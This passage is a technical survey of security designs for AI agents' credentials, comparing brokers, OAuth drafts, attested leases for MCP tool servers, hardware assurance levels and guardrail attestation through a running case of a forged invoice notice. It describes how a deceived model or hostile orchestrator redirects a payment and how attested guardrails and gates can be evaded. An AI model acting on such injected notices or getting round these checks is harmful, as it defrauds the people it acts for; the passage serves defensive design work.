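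Two timing details weaken the guarantee slightly. The prototype refreshes its copy of the revocation counter every five seconds, and the longest delay before it refused all revoked certificates was 5.2 seconds. "Unrevoked" in the theorem therefore means unrevoked according to the broker's copy of the counter. AWS also issues temporary credentials for at least 900 seconds, so a credential remains valid for nearly 15 minutes after the change it was made for. Someone who stole it from the broker could try to reuse it within its limits.

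He and Yu's security tests injected nine kinds of fault, including mismatched requests, reused certificates and a simulated loss of contact with the revocation service. They ran 1,000 cases of each, and no unauthorised change got through. However, none of the nine was a direct call to the target under another identity. The first two deployment assumptions have to rule out that bypass, and whether it is possible depends much more on each operator's configuration than on the broker's code. The tests support the claim that the broker checks certificates correctly, but they are little evidence that a real company could close every other route to the target.

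### Should the agent hold a credential at all?

Some would let the agent hold credentials. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, proposes using existing standards, chiefly OAuth. In OAuth, a program called the client obtains an access token from an authorisation server and presents it to a service to gain access. In the February version of the draft (Kasselman, Lombardo and Rosomakho, 2026), the agent is the client, so it holds the token.

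Dobrin and Chmiel (2026) object to this in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, which presents a separate program that must approve every consequential action. They argue that OAuth is fine for establishing who an agent is but wrong for authorising what it does, because an OAuth token represents the client's intent when the operator's intent should count. They add that an agent holding a token also decides when to use it, so it can skip any check that it is expected, but not forced, to consult.

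The February draft weakens the point about intent, because its tokens name the agent and the user it acts for in separate fields, so a service can tell them apart. The point about possession is much stronger, because an attacker who takes over the orchestrator also gets its tokens.

The strongest argument for the draft is that many services already accept OAuth tokens, so a company can give an agent narrow, short-lived access without rebuilding every target to accept only one caller. Holding a token also doesn't guarantee access, since the service that receives it still decides whether to allow the request and can consult a policy. The draft uses "agent" to mean the orchestrator, not the language model. The July version bars the model from accessing credentials, so a forged notice cannot trick it into revealing one.

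The two sides disagree partly because they worry about different components. The July rule protects the token from a deceived model, but not from a hostile orchestrator. The rule is not enough even with an honest orchestrator, because the orchestrator would attach its token to whatever payment the model requested, and if the token permits any payment, the deceived model's request would send the money to B.

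How much the token permits may matter more than who holds it. The orchestrator in He and Yu's design also holds a valuable certificate, but an attacker could do little harm with it because it is good for only one payment of one amount to one account. An OAuth token with the same limits would be about as safe, and the July draft mentions transaction tokens, which could carry such details. But the target has to enforce those limits, and AWS's own access rules often cannot, which is why He and Yu needed a proxy. Dobrin and Chmiel's conclusion therefore seems right for targets that can grant only broad powers, but less convincing for a bank that could check the account and amount in the token.

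Dobrin and Chmiel were criticising a March 2026 version of the draft by Kasselman and colleagues. By September, an IETF working group had adopted that draft and replaced it with a successor, so the argument may soon change.

### The invoice with a compromised orchestrator

Suppose an attacker has full control of the orchestrator. If the orchestrator proposes a payment to B, the policy engine does not find B in the supplier register, so the airlock issues no certificate. If it obtains a genuine certificate for the payment to A and then asks the broker to pay B, the request does not match the contract. If it sends the certificate for A twice, the second attempt fails because the nonce has already been used. It cannot pay B by calling the bank directly either, because it holds no credentials that the bank accepts.

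The attacker can still withhold the payment, swamp the reviewers with bad proposals, or propose any other payment that the policy allows. A human approver may also believe the forged notice, as under AARM. But the attacker no longer gains anything by searching the orchestrator for a password. This is an improvement on a gateway that relies on the orchestrator having no password but doesn't ensure it.

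### The invoice with a compromised broker host

Code on the broker's machine checks all eight conditions. In the prototype, the broker ran on ordinary Linux machines in AWS, so the host operating system was in the TCB. An attacker who controls that system can skip the checks, use the broker's role to obtain a credential for the payment and send €4,200 to B. The attacker can then use the broker's key to sign a false record of a payment to A.

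The attacker cannot forge a certificate for B as long as the airlock's signing key is on another machine. This doesn't prevent the theft, because the bank doesn't check certificates, but an auditor who later compares the bank statement with the certificates will find a payment that nobody approved. A bank that verified certificates itself could refuse the payment. The execution-finality drafts describe this approach, using isolated hardware.

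The damage could also extend well beyond one invoice, because taking credentials away from many agents concentrates their power in the broker, which can act on every system it serves. He and Yu suggest running the broker in either a secure enclave, a form of TEE, or a restricted private network, but the two offer very different protection. An enclave could take the host operating system out of the TCB if the host has no other way to obtain the broker's role. A private network makes the broker harder to reach, but it offers no protection from an attacker who already controls the machine.

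## ACLE-MCP: the remote tool server must prove what it runs

He and Yu's broker makes each change itself, so no separate tool server can switch the account after approval. A company can't use this design when the tool belongs to someone else. To pay invoices through an outside payment service, for example, it has to send the request to a machine it doesn't run and rely on whatever program handles it there.

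*ACLE-MCP* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes requiring a short-lived permit, called an attested capability lease, for every risky call to a remote tool server. An issuer grants the permit only after a verifier has checked which software the server is running.

### A valid token does not identify the program

OAuth determines whether a client may use a service, but not which program will handle a call the client later makes with the same token. Before that call, the provider may roll the server back to a version with a known flaw, an intruder may replace the program, or a new proxy may forward requests to a component the customer does not know about. In each case, the server keeps the same address, accepts the token and returns well-formed results. Ding and colleagues call this the "post-authorization execution trust gap".

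The usual protections don't prove what code a remote tool server runs. The security rules in Model Context Protocol (2026) tie a token to the server it is meant for, but not to the code behind that server's address. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) makes a similar point about TLS, the protocol for secure web connections, which shows only that the client reached the address it asked for. *ETDI* (2025) explains that a provider can also change the code on its server without notifying the client. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, calls such a change a "rug pull" when it makes an initially trustworthy server harmful.

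Some evidence suggests that this matters in practice. GitGuardian's *Breaking MCP Server Hosting* describes a flaw at Smithery, a company that hosts MCP servers, which exposed a credential that could be used to run code on more than 3,000 of them. GitGuardian reported the flaw in June 2025, Smithery fixed it within two days, and no evidence emerged that anyone had exploited it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* describes an email tool that worked as advertised for fifteen versions before its behaviour changed. Users installed that tool themselves, so it is only an analogy for a remote server. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 59 tools on published servers over eleven weeks and found that 7 changed their responses without a change in version number.

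Ding and colleagues want a server to execute a call only under this condition:

*Allow*(*E*) ⇒ *OAuthOK* ∧ *FreshWorkload*(*wid*, *s*, *τ*, *ρ*) ∧ *WithinBounds*(*E*, *I*)

*I* is the call that the customer authorised and *E* is what the provider is about to execute. The workload *wid* is the running program together with its container or virtual machine and its settings, *s* is its state, *τ* is the time of the evidence about it, and *ρ* is the minimum standard the customer demands. OAuth covers only the first term.

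### From appraisal to lease

The agent's orchestrator, which Ding and colleagues call the "Host", first writes down the limits of the call. It also assigns a risk class, which uncertainty can raise but never lower. A low-risk read can go ahead with an ordinary token if both sides' policies allow it. A medium-risk call needs a lease and a reasonably recent appraisal. A high-risk call, such as a payment, needs a fresher appraisal and a lease that is either shorter or single-use.

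Next comes the appraisal, which uses remote attestation. The verifier checks the signature on the server's evidence, the age of the evidence and the software measurements, and then signs a short result:

*AR* = Sign(*wid*, *state*, *ts*, *exp*, *pid*, *verdict*)

The result specifies the workload, its state, the period for which the result is valid (*ts* to *exp*), the version of the provider's policy (*pid*) and the verdict. A separate lease issuer combines this result with the OAuth token and the limits of the call. If the customer's and the provider's policies conflict, the issuer refuses to issue a lease. For the invoice, the lease might contain the following:

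| Field | Invoice example |
|---|---|
| Audience and workload | The payment service and the appraised program |
| Tool, operation and object | Payment tool, transfer, supplier A's invoice |
| Parameter bounds | €4,200 to account A |
| Side-effect budget | One transfer |
| Permitted downstream components | The bank's interface |
| Constraints on order and state | Only after the invoice has passed validation |
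| Sender's key | The orchestrator's public key |
| Links to earlier decisions | Issuer, subject, digest of the appraisal, policy versions |
| Lifetime | Expiry time and unique identifier |
| Receipt obligation | A record that ties the result to this lease |

The orchestrator sends the token, the lease and the request to the Execution Gate, a provider-side component directly in front of the payment code. The gate validates the token and then the lease. It requires proof that the sender holds the private key matching the one in the lease, so a thief who copies the lease can't use it. It checks that the appraisal and the lease name the same workload and that the appraisal is fresh enough. It then rejects any forbidden reuse and compares the request with every limit in the lease. The payment code runs only after all these checks pass.

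The replay rule has a weak point. Ding and colleagues write that the gate consumes the lease immediately before the tool's logic begins, but their algorithm marks a single-use lease as consumed in its last step, after the payment code has run. If the algorithm were implemented literally, two simultaneous copies of a request could both pass the reuse check before either marked the lease as consumed. A crash just after the payment would also leave the lease unmarked. He and Yu's broker avoids both problems by reserving its nonce first. The main tests of ACLE-MCP handled one request at a time, so they could not have exposed the race.

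### Who is trusted

Ding and colleagues trust four components: the orchestrator code that sets each call's limits, the verifier, the lease issuer and the Execution Gate. They treat the application behind the gate, its deployment settings and any downstream proxy as possibly hostile. Prompt injection, bad planning by the orchestrator and undeclared dependencies are out of scope.

ACLE-MCP checks the tool server and relies on part of the orchestrator, whereas AARM treats the orchestrator as hostile and leaves the tool server's behaviour to others.

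The list leaves out some things the design needs, including the hardware that signs the evidence. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a design for a verifier, explicitly assumes that the hardware cannot sign false measurements, although physical attacks, the subject of *TEE Anchor* (2026), can defeat that assumption. It also points out that a verifier is itself a target, because it has to parse complicated files that an attacker may have written, and often does so with libraries prone to memory errors.

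The more awkward omission is whoever decides which software counts as acceptable. In ACLE-MCP, the provider decides this through its policy, so it could add a dishonest build to the accepted list and the appraisal would succeed. The customer could prevent this by naming particular builds in its own standard *ρ*, but would then have to know what those builds contain.

### The provider controls the gate

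The gate is outside the application, so an intruder who takes over the application can't switch it off. But the provider, or the platform it rents, runs the gate, and nothing in the design stops a dishonest provider from routing around it. Ding and colleagues assume that the gate is "non-bypassable" and say that the guarantee does not apply to any path around it.

A dishonest provider could cheat without a second entrance. The gate checks that the appraisal and the lease name the same workload, but they can match even if the gate forwards the request to a different program. The provider could keep a genuine copy of the payment software running for the verifier to inspect and use another copy to handle the money. The design therefore depends on the gate identifying where it sends each request and forwarding it only to the appraised workload.

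*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same weakness in encrypted connections. Checking that a server's certificate and attestation are both valid is not enough if they belong to different machines. In the paper's system, the confidential virtual machine attests the temporary key for the current connection, and the client holds back its data until it has verified that key. This confirms that the program the client checked is the one receiving the request.

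*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) goes further, with a router that passes an agent's requests to model providers. The client's encrypted connection ends inside a protected enclave. Before sending anything, the client checks the enclave's code, which includes a fixed list of destinations. The router's operator can make a request fail but cannot read, change or redirect it. The trusted path is 851 lines of code and adds about six milliseconds per request.

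A payment provider could build something similar by putting the gate and the payment code in one enclave that the customer checks directly. Ding and colleagues mention that the gate could be a confidential-computing wrapper, but they did not build one. The bank credential would also have to be available only to the attested code. If the provider kept a copy elsewhere, another of its programs could pay B without any request from the customer.

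So ACLE-MCP suits a customer who thinks the provider is honest but may have lost control of one of its applications. Many customers are probably in that position. The provider would still have to isolate the gate well. At Smithery, an attacker could also have used the exposed credential to run code on part of the company's own infrastructure, and a gate hosted there might have been compromised along with the servers it protected.

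### What the tests covered

Ding and colleagues built the verifier, lease issuer, gate and tool service as separate Python programs. In the main experiments they simulated the OAuth tokens, the software appraisal and the proof of the sender's key. They compared ACLE-MCP with four weaker arrangements on four kinds of legitimate task and six kinds of attack, repeating each ten times. The attacks included calling the wrong tool, running steps in the wrong order, inserting an extra step and changing the meaning of a request while it was streaming.

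| Arrangement | Attacks blocked | 95th-percentile latency |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth token only | 0% | 12.20 ms |
| Token, with an appraisal at connection | 0% | 17.30 ms |
| Limits and order of steps, no appraisal | 83% | 11.06 ms |
| Short-lived permit, no appraisal | 67% | 11.57 ms |
| Full ACLE-MCP | 100% | 15.34 ms |

All five arrangements completed every legitimate task. But the table is weak evidence for attestation, because none of the six attacks simply replaces the server's program. An arrangement with no appraisal blocked five of them.

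A second, more relevant experiment used 19 attacks that the full design should block, again ten times each, and removed one group of checks at a time. The full design blocked all 190 attempts. Removing the appraisal and the link to a particular workload let 30 through, all involving compromised, substituted or mismatched workloads. Removing the sender's proof let 20 through, as did removing the freshness check. Removing the limits on downstream components let 30 through, and removing receipts let 40 through.

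These results show that no group of checks makes another redundant. But Ding and colleagues wrote both the attacks and the checks, and removing each group let back in the attacks that group was meant to stop, so we can't tell from these results how the design would fare against an inventive attacker.

The freshness results are probably the most useful. The experiments let the workload change between its appraisal and the call, and varied how old an appraisal the gate would accept. A limit of 50 milliseconds blocked every such attack, 500 milliseconds blocked 60%, and five seconds blocked none. An appraisal made when the client connects, perhaps hours before the call, therefore gives hardly any protection against a later swap.

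The strict limit may be hard to meet on real hardware. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) measured about 98 milliseconds just to generate one attestation on Amazon's cloud. A provider might have to accept a wider window or, as Ding and colleagues also suggest, cancel leases whenever it changes the workload.

The extra latency, 3.14 milliseconds or 25.7% over the token alone, should not carry much weight either, because it comes from 40 requests per arrangement, with a simulated verifier and cached appraisals. The arrangement that checks only at connection was slower than the full design, which suggests the timings are quite noisy. Separate trials confirmed that the gate works with real OAuth tokens, a standard MCP server and a software TPM, but no test used a complete chain of trust down to hardware.

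### Known code can still decide badly

The main objection is that attestation "proves code identity, not benignity", as Xie and colleagues write. The expected code may still make bad decisions or receive false data.

Proof-of-Guardrail, the system Jin and colleagues built, is a good test of the objection because the attested code is itself a safety check. Users of a remote agent usually have to take the developer's word that a guardrail, meaning a filter on the agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs, is switched on. Here the developer puts a public wrapper program containing the guardrail into a TEE. The hardware records a measurement *m* of the wrapper, and the developer then loads the private agent into it. For a user's input *x* and the agent's response *r*, the hardware signs *m* together with a commitment:

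*d* = Hash(*x*, *r*)

The user checks the signature, compares *m* with the published wrapper and recomputes *d*. This takes about five milliseconds. The user has to trust Amazon, whose cloud software takes the measurement and protects the signing key. Jin and colleagues altered the guardrail's code in 10 trials, the signed document in 100 and the response in another 100, and verification detected every change. The TEE made responses and guardrail checks 25% to 38% slower, and the machine cost about 18.5 times as much per hour as a small ordinary one.

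The proof works, but the guardrail it covers is not especially effective. Jin and colleagues tested two guardrails, and one of them, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe content in their test data. A valid proof can therefore accompany a response that the guardrail should have blocked. Jin and colleagues insist that nobody should interpret or advertise the system as proof of safety.

They give two further reasons. Users can check the guardrail only if its code is public, but that also lets a malicious developer study it and write an agent that evades it. Their example is a financial news agent that gives false advice along with a valid proof. The measurement also doesn't cover the private agent, so if a flaw in the wrapper lets the agent run commands inside the TEE, it can bypass the guardrail without changing *m*.

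Two details of the prototype limit the proof further. The wrapper sends text to Llama Guard through an outside service, so the attestation covers the code that calls the model but not the model itself. In the version where the agent offers proofs in a chat, the commitment leaves out *x*, so a user can confirm that the response came through the guardrail but not which question it answered.

The objection is weaker for a payment server than for a chatbot's filter. A short program that checks a lease and calls a bank can be public, and experts can review it line by line. Attestation then confirms that the server loaded the program they reviewed. But the data problem remains. If the request names supplier A and the server looks up the account in its own address book, an attacker who edits the address book can send the money to B without changing any attested code. Putting the account number in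 the lease is safer.

Another approach is to test what a server does. Chen and colleagues record a trusted tool's responses to a set of test inputs, then later resend a secret selection of those inputs and compare the answers. This needs no special hardware or help from the provider. In one trial with an agent, it reduced the number of tasks corrupted by replaced tools from 15 of 16 to 9. But it misses changes that the test inputs don't trigger and changes that don't affect the response. For example, a server that pays B but reports a successful payment to A would pass the test. Few companies would want to send test payments anyway.

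Metere's alternative combines a signed document, which certifies a server's identity and the sensitivity of the data it may handle, with a list of the tools the agent may use there. This would keep an agent away from unknown servers and stop it from calling dangerous tools on known ones. It does not cover the code that runs behind a permitted tool, and Metere says an admitted server can still misbehave.

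### The invoice with a replaced payment server

Suppose an intruder replaces the program at the payment service with one that accepts a request to pay A, pays B and reports success. Neither OAuth alone nor AARM would detect this.

Under ACLE-MCP, the verifier finds an unexpected measurement, the issuer grants no lease and the gate blocks the payment. The supplier has to wait, but the €4,200 stays in the company's account. This protection works only if the provider's list of accepted builds does not include the intruder's build.

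If the intruder waits for the appraisal and swaps the program before the call, the outcome depends on the freshness limit. With a five-second limit, the swap would probably succeed. The intruder could also leave the approved program in place and exploit a bug in it while it runs. A measurement taken at start-up would not change, so the lease would be genuine and the money could still go to B. The money could also go to B if the intruder reaches the gate or if the provider is the thief.

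The design does not protect against the forged notice. If the model treats it as genuine and the orchestrator accepts the new account, the orchestrator will write account B into the call's limits. The verifier will find the right software on the payment server, the issuer will grant a lease for B, and the server will pay the thief. A hostile orchestrator could also write B into the limits deliberately. The company would need another check to approve the account first, such as AARM's register rule or the airlock in He and Yu's design, and the lease issuer would have to take the call's limits from that check instead of from the orchestrator.

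## Agent Authenticator: four assurance levels for an agent's keys

ACLE-MCP lets a customer check the software on a remote server. A service also needs to check the agents that call it, but it cannot tell from an ordinary access token who is using the token or how its owner stores it. *Agent Authenticator* (Santhanalakshmi Ganesan, November 2026) proposes that agents identify themselves with keys held in hardware, and that services learn how well the hardware protects those keys. No full implementation exists, and the security analysis is informal.

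Credential theft is the motivation for Agent Authenticator. In 2025, malicious versions of Nx, a set of software build tools, collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, partly by having the AI tools installed there search for secrets. A worm called Shai-Hulud stole developers' publishing tokens and used them to insert itself into the packages those developers maintained. Both attacks relied on secrets that work for anyone who holds them, from any machine.

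People can avoid this with passkeys. A passkey is a pair of keys for one website. The private key, often kept in secure hardware, signs a fresh challenge at each login. The browser supplies the site's address, so a fake bank site can't obtain a signature that works at the real one. But a passkey needs a human gesture each time, so an agent working alone can't use one.

### Who does what

The design has five parties:

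- The agent is the process driven by the model, plus every program it starts. The design treats all of this as untrusted.
- The runtime launches the agent and owns its network connections. It takes the destination from the live encrypted connection, as a browser would, so the model can't name a false one.
- The authenticator is a daemon (a background program) that runs with separate privileges from the agent. It keeps the keys in secure hardware, checks each request against the agent's limits, and signs.
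- The relying service is whatever the agent calls, such as the bank.
- The human approver has an ordinary passkey, possibly on another device.

Earlier sections call the runtime the orchestrator. AARM and the broker by He and Yu treat it as hostile, but Agent Authenticator relies on it for protection against false destinations. A hostile runtime could connect to a thief's server that relays a challenge from the bank, and tell the authenticator that the connection is to the bank.

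The authenticator creates a separate key for each pair of agent and service, so a key registered at a bank does not work at a code repository.

### The mandate and the signed action

Before an agent can use a key, the approver signs a mandate *M*. It names the agent's key, the authenticator and the minimum assurance level. It also specifies which services and actions are permitted, which actions need fresh approval, whether the agent may delegate to another agent, and when the mandate expires. The approver's passkey signs a hash of *M* as if it were a login challenge, so existing passkeys work unchanged.

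For each action, the authenticator then signs a structure called AgentData:

*D* = (*service*, *origin*, *challenge*, *key*, Hash(*M*), *level*, *counter*, *action*, *mb*, *ha*)

The flag *mb* means the action is within the mandate, and *ha* means a person approved this particular action. When *ha* is set, the approver's passkey must also have signed Hash(*D*). Because *D* contains a single-use challenge and one action, nobody can reuse that approval for another payment.

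The relying service makes its own checks, in this order:

1. The key exists in its records and nobody has revoked it.
2. The service identifier and origin match its own.
3. The challenge is fresh and unused.
4. The signature is valid.
5. The counter has increased. If not, someone may have cloned the key, and the service revokes it.
6. The mandate's hash matches the registered mandate, which has not expired.
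7. The mandate permits the action.
8. The assurance level satisfies both the mandate and the service's own policy.
9. If the action needs human approval, a valid approval of this *D* accompanies it.

The service then issues a short-lived access token that works only together with the agent's key.

This gives the bank more to check than it had in He and Yu's design, where it accepted whatever the broker sent. But the approval covers one action, and the bank replies with a token that the agent's side uses afterwards. If that token allowed any payment, the runtime could get approval to pay account A and then pay account B. Santhanalakshmi Ganesan uses an OAuth extension that can express narrow permissions, but does not explicitly require the token to permit only the approved action, which would be necessary for payments.

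### The four levels

To check how an agent stores its key, a service would normally have to support each hardware vendor's attestation format. The Agent Authenticator converts the vendor's evidence into a standard form with one of four assurance levels, and a verifier appraises the result.

| Level | Requirement | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Software keys | None given |
| AL1 | Keys in a platform keystore without hardware isolation, or cloud workload identity only | None given |
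| AL2 | Keys in dedicated secure hardware, host software not isolated | TPM 2.0, Apple's Secure Enclave, Android StrongBox |
| AL3 | Keys in a TEE that also isolates the agent's code, with the runtime measured | AMD SEV-SNP, Intel TDX, AWS Nitro, Arm CCA |

With "cloud workload identity", the cloud platform confirms the identity of a program running on it, without separate evidence about a hardware key. Santhanalakshmi Ganesan expects a developer's laptop to reach AL2 and a confidential machine in the cloud to reach AL3.

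The levels up to AL2 differ in where the key is kept. AL3 also depends on whether the host can interfere with the code that uses the key.

### "Publishing requires AL2 and human approval"

The paper gives this as an example of a policy that a service could write without mentioning any particular hardware. Leaving out the other checks, it amounts to:

*Allow*(publish) ⇒ *level* ≥ 2 ∧ *ha* ∧ ValidApproval(*D*)

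Suppose an agent on a laptop with a TPM wants to publish version 2.1 of a software package. The authenticator checks the mandate, which permits publishing only with approval, so it sends a summary to the developer's phone. The developer approves with a passkey. The TPM then signs *D* with the key it holds, and the package registry confirms the assurance level and the approval before it issues a token.

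An agent with a software key would fail even with the developer's approval, and an agent in a confidential virtual machine would fail without that approval, despite being at AL3. The hardware requirement stops a worm from copying the key and publishing from another machine, while the approval requirement stops malware on the laptop from publishing unnoticed. Santhanalakshmi Ganesan expects the two requirements together to block Shai-Hulud, though this judgement is based on reports of the incident and nobody has tested it.

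The approval covers only the details in *D*. If *D* contained just the package's name and version, malware could replace the files between the approval and the upload. Adding a fingerprint of the files to *D* would prevent this, provided the registry checked the fingerprint against the files it received. The developer would still have to notice any files that were already harmful before approving them.

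### What AL2 leaves open

At AL2, the hardware doesn't protect the host software, and the threat model excludes attackers with administrator or kernel privileges on a developer's machine. Such an attacker can't copy a key out of a TPM but may still be able to use it. The authenticator identifies its callers by process lineage (which program started which) and by code signatures where the operating system offers them. The kernel records the lineage, so anyone who controls the kernel can make a malicious program look like the agent's runtime. The section on hardware keystores covers measurements of how attackers misuse protected keys in this way.

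Malware with no special privileges might also pass the lineage check. The threat model includes a malicious installation script running under the agent's user account, and the authenticator is supposed to refuse requests from outside the family of processes it launched. But coding agents often install packages themselves, and an installation script run by the agent belongs to that family. To block it, the authenticator would have to accept requests from the runtime itself but not from its descendants. The paper does not state this requirement explicitly.

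Human approval helps with both problems because malware can't forge the passkey signature, but it helps less once an attacker controls the laptop's kernel. The authenticator writes the summary that the approver reads, and an ordinary passkey signs the hash without checking it against the summary. The attacker could therefore alter the authenticator so that the phone displays "pay supplier A" while the hash belongs to a payment to supplier B. To prevent this, the phone would need an application that receives all of *D*, displays the action from it and computes the hash itself.

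The authenticator also keeps a signed log in which each entry includes a hash of the one before. Every assertion sent to a relying service includes the latest hash, so an attacker can't delete old entries without detection. The log is useful after a break-in, but an attacker who gets the authenticator to sign a payment in the normal way leaves an entry that looks legitimate.

### AIGA: grading the agent

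*AI Governance and Accountability Protocol (AIGA)* (Aylward, 2026) bases its hardware requirements on the agent's potential for harm. AIGA is an individual draft, not a standard. It was submitted to the IETF in January 2026 and has an expiry date of 30 July 2026. It proposes a network of regional authorities that certify agents and approve some of their actions. On the agent's machine, a component called the AIGA kernel (not the operating system's kernel) intercepts critical operations and enforces policy.

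| Tier | Examples | Protection required | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Chatbots, filters | Software attestation | Audit only |
| T1 | Coding assistants | Software attestation and audit | Asynchronous, 5 seconds |
| T2 | Trading bots, vehicles | Certified hardware or a TEE | Asynchronous, 1 second |
| T3 | Critical infrastructure, artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Several TEEs and an HSM | Synchronous, 100 milliseconds |
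| T4 | Weaponised systems, export-controlled AGI | Air gap and control by several parties | A person in the loop |

The authority assigns a tier based on the agent's potential for harm, its financial impact, its access to sensitive data, its autonomy, its ability to modify itself, and how irreversible its actions are.

From T2 upwards, AIGA requires the agent's identity key to stay inside a TEE or an HSM. Its table is less firm, since it accepts "certified hardware" as an alternative to a TEE at those tiers, and Aylward calls the table illustrative and tunable. The draft is inconsistent about where the AIGA kernel itself must run. One passage requires every kernel to run in a TEE, an HSM or equivalent certified infrastructure. Another lets T0 and T1 agents rely on software attestation, in which the kernel computes a code over its own program and a fresh number from the authority. That is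 weak evidence, because a modified kernel could keep a clean copy of the original program and compute the code over the copy.

"TEE or HSM" also treats as one category two things that the Agent Authenticator's levels separate. An HSM that only stores keys doesn't protect policy code running on the ordinary host, whereas a TEE can protect both the keys and that code.

AIGA uses separate rules to handle the risk of individual actions. Aylward's examples include one that automatically approves financial transactions up to $1,000 and another that sends larger ones to a finance review board. The €4,200 payment would therefore go to the board whatever hardware the agent ran on.

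### NVIDIA's regulated profile: grading the deployment

NVIDIA's Secure Agent Workspace is a reference design in which each user's agent runs in its own virtual machine. The basic version puts controls around that machine. Phase II, a more advanced version, adds a sandbox inside the machine and a credential proxy, which inserts passwords into outgoing requests so that the agent never sees them. According to NVIDIA's *Agent Blueprint Patterns*, the Phase II profiles are meant for regulated industries such as finance, healthcare and defence.

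NVIDIA describes the regulated profile only briefly. According to NVIDIA's *Security And Governance Model*, the profile moves the credential proxy out of the virtual machine and uses a credential broker backed by an HSM. The broker is an "integration dependency", so the reference design does not supply it. Confidential computing is optional, and recommended especially where the customer does not trust the host's operator. NVIDIA's *Red Hat OpenShift Virtualization Reference Implementation*, the version for a company's own servers, describes neither the regulated profile nor an HSM-backed broker.

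The profile is named after the customer's industry, and technically it mainly changes where secrets are kept. An attacker who gains root inside the virtual machine can't read a password held outside it, but might still get the proxy to use it. AL2 has the same gap. Confidential computing would not close it, because the attacker is already inside the protected machine.

NVIDIA's *Always-on, Autonomous Agents, Now Safe for the AI Factory* claims that the enforcement added in Phase II survives a compromise of the operating system in the virtual machine. The security page supports a narrower claim. The sandbox depends on features of the virtual machine's kernel, so an attacker who controls that kernel could probably disable the sandbox. The network filter and the switch that stops the machine should survive because they are outside the virtual machine, and so should the secrets if the proxy runs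 elsewhere.

NVIDIA's *Operating Properties* lets agents read, search, summarise and draft without review, but requires human approval before they change, delete, send or publish anything. NVIDIA's *What Is Secure Agent Workspace?* describes a signed delegation record that, much like a mandate, sets the task, resources, tools and duration.

### Can one scale express all of this?

The three schemes divide the work differently:

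| Scheme | Risk of the action | Protection of the key | Power of the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Authenticator | Mandate and human approval | AL0 to AL2 | Enters only at AL3 |
| AIGA | Separate rules, in addition to a tier for the agent's overall risk | Follows from the tier | Follows from the tier, unclear at T2 |
| NVIDIA's regulated profile | Human approval for consequential actions | Proxy outside the virtual machine, HSM-backed broker | Optional confidential computing |

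Risk belongs on a separate scale from the key's storage and the host's power. It determines how much protection an action needs, while they determine how much a machine provides. A bank could require AL3 for large payments and AL1 for reading a balance, and it would need to know both the action and the assurance level to apply that rule. AIGA combines the two scales by assigning hardware to each tier, so a T2 agent needs the same hardware for a trivial request as for a large trade.

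Protection of the key and protection from the host can't always share a scale either. Suppose *k* measures how hard the key is to copy and *h* how well the signing code is protected from the host. One machine is at least as good as another on both counts only if:

*k*₁ ≥ *k*₂ ∧ *h*₁ ≥ *h*₂

If an attacker takes over the kernel of a laptop whose key is in a TPM, the key stays in the TPM, but the attacker can request signatures. A confidential virtual machine that keeps its key in its own memory prevents its host from requesting signatures, but if the agent takes over the kernel inside the virtual machine, it can copy the key. Neither machine is better on both counts, so a single scale has to rank one above the other and lose some information.

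The Agent Authenticator ranks the confidential machine higher. A service that requires "AL2 or above" to ensure that nobody can copy the key might therefore accept a machine where a break-in would expose it. Whether this could happen depends on the implementation. Santhanalakshmi Ganesan writes that keys never leave secure hardware, but also that a cloud key service releases them once the environment passes attestation. A separate enclave for the authenticator would avoid the problem, but it would remain if the authenticator and the agent shared one confidential machine. The section on Airlock discusses that weakness.

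The US standards institute NIST had a related problem with people's logins. Its old guidelines used one level for both proof of identity and strength of authentication, so an agency that wanted strong authentication also had to collect and protect personal details it might not need. NIST's *Mic Drop* announced three separate levels, for identity, authentication and federation (passing a login from one organisation to another). NIST still expects many agencies to choose the same level for all three, according to the guideline text reproduced in OpenID Foundation Japan's *Determining Levels of Assurance*.

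That suggests agents could reasonably use both approaches. A single number is easy to put in a policy and will often be adequate, but AgentData could also carry separate values for key protection and host isolation with little extra effort. Services that need the distinction could then set a requirement for each.

### The invoice at AL1, AL2 and AL3

The assurance level makes no difference when the model has been deceived. If the mandate specifies account A, the authenticator and the bank both reject a payment to account B, but if it allows any payment up to €5,000 without fresh approval, the money goes to the thief even at AL3. A compromised payment provider could also switch the account, whatever the level, if the provider rather than the bank is the relying service.

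The level matters when an attacker has broken into the agent's machine. Suppose the mandate is the broad one.

At AL1, the key is in an ordinary keystore, so the attacker may be able to copy it and pay B from another computer with a valid signature. The attacker has to choose a counter value higher than the last one. When the real agent next signs with its own lower value, the bank detects the clone and revokes the key, but the money has already gone.

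At AL2, the attacker can use the key only through the captured laptop. An attacker who controls its kernel can make the authenticator sign a payment to B, and the bank will correctly record that the key was in secure hardware. The company can end this access by disconnecting the laptop, but that does not recover the €4,200. Requiring approval for each payment would help, unless the attacker can also falsify the summary on the approver's phone.

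At AL3, an attacker who controls only the host's kernel can no longer read the key or change the code that asks for signatures, but can still delay the payment or feed the agent another forged notice. A flaw in the software inside the protected machine would still let an attacker request a payment to B.

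## Hardware keystores: protecting a signing key and judging what it signs

At the Agent Authenticator's level AL2, an attacker who controls a laptop's kernel can't copy a key out of its TPM but may still get the TPM to sign. Often the attacker doesn't need to control the kernel. If an agent requests signatures as part of its job, a forged notice that misleads the model may be enough. In *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, Sambrook and Sovio (2026) measured how often such notices work and built checks against them.

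Sambrook and Sovio's agents sign software changes, contracts and emails for an operator. The private key for such work usually sits in a file, an environment variable or a container's memory, where other programs can read it. Software vaults only partly help, because they release the raw key when it is used. Sambrook and Sovio therefore move the key into a hardware keystore, their term for an HSM, a TPM or a smart card.

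### What the device receives

Programs reach most such devices through a standard interface called PKCS#11. A program logs in, names a key by a number called a handle, and sends the data to sign. In simplified form, the device computes:

*s* = Sign(*k*, Hash(*m*))

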